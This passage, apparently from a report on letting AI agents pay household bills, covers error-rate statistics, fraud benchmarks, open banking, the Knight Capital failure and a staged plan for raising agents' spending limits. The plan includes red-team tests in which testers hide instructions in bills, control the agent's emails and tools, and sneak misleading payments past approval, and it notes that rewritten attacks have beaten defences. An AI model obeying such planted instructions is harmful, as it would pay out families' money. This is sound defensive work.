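The limit of two cents in average losses per payment is a choice, but it is fairly small compared with the $0.25 of time saved by skipping approval in the earlier example. If every wrong payment loses an unrecoverable $200, the agent can make at most one wrong payment in 10,000, or 0.01%.

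### The rule of three

Suppose an agent makes *n* payments and gets none of them wrong. If each payment independently has a chance *p* of going wrong, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

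If an agent makes *n* payments in a trial without a mistake, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/*n*, or 0.1% for 3,000 payments. An agent with that error rate would complete such a trial without a mistake only about one time in 20, so a clean trial is good evidence that the true rate is lower. The true rate could be far below the bound. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly.

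The last column of the table shows how much a wrong payment could cost if the average loss has to stay within two cents.

| Payments without a mistake | Upper bound on the error rate | Largest acceptable loss per mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About $7 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $200 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | $2,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | $20,000 |

Forestell's thousand purchases would therefore justify a limit of about $7. A household that pays ten bills a month would need 25 years to make 3,000 payments, so it can't test its own agent properly. A company with 10,000 such customers could observe 30,000 payments in nine days.

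Lowering the limit from $20,000 to $200 reduces the number of payments needed as evidence by a factor of 100. For a wallet that holds only $10, a customer might reasonably ask for no evidence, because they already know the most they can lose.

One mistake doesn't have to end a trial. It raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 4.7/*n*, so the agent would need about 47,000 payments instead of 30,000 to support the same 0.01% bound. With two mistakes it would need about 63,000. This matters because even an agent with a true error rate of 0.001%, ten times better than required, has about a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 30,000 payments.

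The developer must decide in advance how to handle mistakes and must report every trial. Suppose it tests 20 versions of an agent on 3,000 payments each, and every version has a true error rate of 0.1%. There is about a 64% chance that at least one version makes no errors by luck. If the developer publishes only that result, customers will think the agent is better than it is.

### When a clean record misleads

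The rule of three assumes that payments are independent, but 3,000 payments might go to only 30 companies. If the agent's mistakes come from bill layouts that confuse it, the trial has tested only 30 layouts. By the same rule, an agent with a perfect record could still misread the bills of up to about 10% of other companies. A trial therefore needs many companies as well as many payments.

The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every mistake. If auditors find only half of the wrong payments, 30,000 payments with no detected errors support an upper bound of 0.02% on the error rate instead of 0.01%. Customers' approvals don't reliably reveal mistakes, because people often approve requests without looking. Auditors should compare each payment with the company's own record of what the customer owed. They should also wait perhaps 60 days before counting a payment as clean, so that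 customers have time to read their statements and complain.

A trial can also miss rare large losses. Suppose one payment in 100,000 empties a $20,000 account. The average loss is 20 cents per payment, ten times the target, but a trial of 30,000 payments has about a 74% chance of including no such loss. A firm limit on how much money the agent can reach protects against these losses much better than a longer trial.

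The rule works if future payments resemble the tested ones. Attackers break this assumption most completely, because they deliberately look for a message unlike anything in the trial and can reuse it once it works. If testers made 300 attacks and all of them failed, they could calculate an upper bound of 1% on the success rate, but it would apply only to attacks like theirs. Rewriting attacks has got them past defences that stopped the originals.

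### Comparing agents with cards, people and direct debits

Customers already lose some money through ordinary payments, so it would be unfair to demand that agents lose none. Official fraud figures are the easiest comparison to find. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026), fraud affected about one payment in 10,000. If an agent makes 30,000 clean payments, that can rule out a rate that high.

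Most of the other figures measure fraud as a share of the money spent. They come from the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, which covers large US debit card issuers; the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banking trade body; and the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) from the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB). The European report covers the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

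| Type of payment | Fraud as a share of value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US debit cards, 2023 | 0.176% | Federal Reserve |
| UK cards, 2025 | 0.057% | UK Finance |
| EEA cards, 2024 | 0.033% | EBA and ECB |
| EEA bank transfers, 2024 | 0.001% | EBA and ECB |
| EEA direct debits, 2024 | 0.001% | EBA and ECB |

Fraud rates can look very different when measured by value instead of by number of payments. *Open Banking Payments & Fraud Monitor* (Delesalle and Davey, 2026) compares payments that British customers make through outside companies with the wider industry. In 2025, fraud affected 0.017% of payments made through outside companies and 0.043% across the industry. But by value, the rates were 0.035% and 0.026%, because the average fraudulent payment made through an outside company was much larger.

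If an agent gets 0.01% of its payments wrong, loses $200 on each mistake and spends $50 on an average payment, its mistakes cost 0.04% of the money it spends. That is slightly more than the share of card spending lost to fraud in Europe and slightly less than the share lost in Britain.

Losses from an agent's mistakes would mostly add to fraud losses, because a thief can still steal the customer's card. An agent that loses 0.04% through its own errors would more than double the total loss rate on a European card.

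The losses customers bear themselves also matter. UK Finance reports that banks refund almost all victims of card fraud. US debit cardholders bore 21.8% of fraud losses in 2023, or about $3.84 for every $10,000 spent. If users had to bear the loss from an agent's mistakes, as often happens under current rules, an agent that meets the two-cent target on $50 payments would cost them about $4 per $10,000, about as much as debit card fraud already costs US cardholders.

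The closest comparison to tricking an agent into paying is a scam in which people are tricked into sending the money themselves. Figures for 2023 from the PSR, Britain's payments regulator, range from 51 scams per million transactions at The Co-operative Bank to 137 at Metro Bank. These rates depend partly on how often criminals try, so a new agent could have a lower rate simply because few criminals target it yet.

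Good figures for honest human mistakes are much harder to find. The Dutch Payments Association's *Banks investigate incorrect transfers* (2017) counted 14,357 requests to recover misdirected payments between February and December 2016. It traced 73% of them to address book errors, such as picking the wrong person or an old account number. An agent that takes payees from the same address book could repeat those mistakes. The association did not report the total number of payments, so its figures don't give an error rate.

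A survey by the payments company VibePay, reported in lovemoney's *Paid the wrong person or bank account?* (2024), found that about one person in ten had misdirected a payment in the previous year. If each of them did so once and the average person made 120 payments, people misdirected about 0.08% of payments, eight times the error rate the agent is allowed. This estimate is rough because the 120 is an assumption and the survey relies on people's memories.

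A trial could give better evidence on whether agents make fewer payment mistakes than people. It would randomly assign some customers to use the agent and others to pay by hand, then check both groups' payments in the same way. Until someone runs such a trial, claims that agents make fewer mistakes are mostly guesses.

For a monthly electricity bill, an ordinary direct debit is the hardest alternative for an agent to beat. The electricity company collects the amount it billed, so nobody has to read the bill or type in a payee. The 0.001% fraud rate doesn't include honest billing errors, but it still leaves little room for improvement. An agent would have to offer something else, such as fewer overdrafts or a cheaper supplier.

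### How open banking separated reading from paying

Delesalle and Davey studied payments made through open banking, which lets customers allow outside companies to read their bank accounts or start payments from them. The EU's 2015 payment services directive made reading accounts and starting payments separate services. A company that only reads accounts must register and carry insurance. One that starts payments must carry insurance, obtain fuller authorisation and hold at least €50,000 in capital.

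Both services became available under the directive in January 2018, so companies could offer payments without first proving themselves at reading account data. But regulators set a useful precedent by asking more of companies that wanted to start payments. Customers also normally had to authenticate each payment, much as ChatGPT Wallet's users do now.

Standing permission came later and was narrower. It started with Britain's capped recurring payments between a customer's own accounts. Delesalle and Davey report that fraud affected 0.007% of recurring payments in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 0.026% of single payments.

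The lower fraud rate under standing permission, compared with asking each time, may be due more to where the money goes than to the limits, since a thief gains little by moving money into the victim's own savings account. The figures are therefore better evidence for letting agents start with transfers between a customer's own accounts than for the general safety of standing permission. An agent would need about 43,000 payments without an error to show that its total rate of wrong payments was below 0.007%.

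Open banking also shows why monitoring has to continue after approval. The overall share of payments that were fraudulent doubled in a year, from 0.012% to 0.024%. In some cases, fraud through one outside company rose at one bank for a while and then seemed to move to another bank. Delesalle and Davey warn that reporting delays could also explain this pattern. If the criminals were moving, a bank that looked only at its own accounts would see the fraud disappear while customers of other banks were still losing money.

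### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Trading programs have long committed large sums without a person approving each order. Some US brokers even let customers' programs send unchecked orders to an exchange under the broker's name, a practice known as naked access.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, ended this with a rule adopted in November 2010. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or that look like errors or duplicates. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial checks, so it can't leave them to the customer whose program is trading. It must also review the controls at least once a year.

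The rule was already in force when Knight Capital, one of the largest US stock traders, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a series of small software changes:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left it on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled an order. Nobody retested the function, which could no longer tell when to stop.
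3. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server received customer orders with that setting and started running Power Peg again.

Knight Capital's trading system had 212 customer orders to fill. In about 45 minutes, it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks and built up billions of dollars in unwanted positions.

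Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where these positions first appeared, but no software stopped trading when the account passed it. The unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit. Staff had to notice the problem on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them.

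Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, but this caused those servers to run Power Peg too. A payment company that plans to handle a bad update by restoring the previous version should test that process beforehand.

Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after using test data in live trading. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that problem but didn't examine more broadly whether its controls could stop mistaken orders. After the larger loss, Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

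The case is a good argument for automatic limits, but also a reason not to assume that a rule requiring them is enough. Brokers still get them wrong. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's regulator, lists firms that set unreasonable limits, left some types of orders out of their checks, or failed to add up a customer's activity across different systems. An agent with a separate $200 limit on each of two wallets would have this last problem.

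A household's agent differs from Knight in two important ways. Knight mostly lost its own capital, whereas an agent would spend money that a family may need for rent. Knight's software also failed predictably once someone turned on the wrong function, so one well-chosen test in 2005 could have revealed the fault. A language model may misread a bill only occasionally, so its developer has to repeat each test many times after a change.

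### From advice to higher limits

The four levels of autonomy from Mao and colleagues describe how much an agent does alone, but not the evidence it should need to move up a level.

The five stages below do this for paying household bills. The numbers follow from the two-cent target, so a bank or regulator with a different target would need different numbers. In the first stage, for example, reading bills from 300 companies without an error would suggest that the agent misreads at most about 1% of companies' layouts.

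| Stage | Evidence needed to move up | Independent attack test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice only | 3,000 past bills from at least 300 companies, with every payee, amount and date correct | Testers hide instructions in bills to change the advice or extract private data |
| 2. Simulated payments | 30,000 clean payments, including repeated bills, lost connections and accounts without enough money | Testers control the emails, web pages, saved notes and tools the agent uses |
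| 3. Real payments with approval | 3,000 payments that the agent prepared correctly before anyone approved them | Testers try to get misleading payments past the approval prompt |
| 4. Up to $20 a payment and $50 a week without asking | 30,000 clean payments | Testers control the model completely and try to exceed the limits or pay someone who isn't on the allowlist |
| 5. Up to $200 a payment and $500 a week without asking | 300,000 clean payments before any increase to $2,000 a payment | The same test against many accounts at once |

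The developer shouldn't choose or supervise the people who test the agent by attacking it. These testers need to know how the agent works and have several rounds to improve their attacks, and they should get a bonus for each attack that succeeds. They should use test accounts so that no customer loses money.

From the fourth stage on, the testers assume that someone will eventually trick the model, so they no longer have to do it themselves. They send the wallet whatever payment requests they like and check whether it refuses them. This test is much more conclusive than attacking the model, because ordinary software either allows a $21 payment or doesn't.

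In the third stage, auditors have to record each payment the agent proposes before the customer sees it. If the agent proposes paying $1,426 and the customer corrects it to $142.60, counting only final payments would miss the agent's mistake and overstate its accuracy.

Each stage also needs rules for stopping the trial and for taking authority away.

| Stage | Stop the trial if | After a serious incident or a new model |
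|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reveals private data | Repeat the past bills and the attack test |
| 2 | The wallet allows a payment that breaks its rules | Fix the cause and start counting again from zero |
| 3 | The agent pays without approval | Return to simulated payments |
| 4 | A payment breaks the limits, two mistakes have the same cause, or total losses reach $600 | Repeat the simulation, then return to approved payments |
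| 5 | Any of the same limit failures or repeated mistakes occurs, or average losses exceed two cents per payment | Repeat the simulation, then return to approved payments or the $20 limit, depending on the cause |

The $600 threshold is two cents for each of the 30,000 payments in the fourth stage. A single payment over the limit stops the trial, however small the loss, because it means the wallet's main protection has failed. An ordinary misread bill is less serious, and the trial can continue under the rules the developer set in advance.

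After an incident, the developer should fix the immediate fault and find out why the controls allowed it. If the agent paid a duplicate phone bill, for example, the wallet may also fail to catch duplicate electricity bills. Knight missed this kind of connection when it responded to its earlier loss.

An agent needs retesting after a change to its model, instructions or email-reading tool, or to how the wallet counts payments, because any of these could introduce a fault. Repeating the tests with past bills and simulated payments takes fairly little work because software can run them automatically. The developer can then give the new version to a few customers before everyone else. An update that wrongly sends $200 from each account would lose $2 million if released to 1% of a million customers, but $200 million if released to all of them.

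Evidence from real payments takes longer to collect. A company with 10,000 customers would need nine days to make another 30,000 payments, then 60 days to wait for complaints. A company with 500 customers would need six months to make that many payments before the 60-day wait began. If the smaller company adopted every new model, its agent might never get past the $20 limit. It could keep an older model for payments, but AI companies eventually retire old models, and a newer one may be better at resisting attacks.

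Regulators could reduce this burden by letting small developers share a tested wallet. A developer that changed only its model would have to retest the model, but it could rely on existing evidence that the wallet enforces its limits. The wallet provider would have to tell developers whenever it changed the wallet.

Limits should also return to normal automatically after a temporary increase, as FINRA recommends for brokers. If the household allows $400 for one unusually high winter electricity bill, the wallet should restore the $200 limit as soon as the agent pays it.
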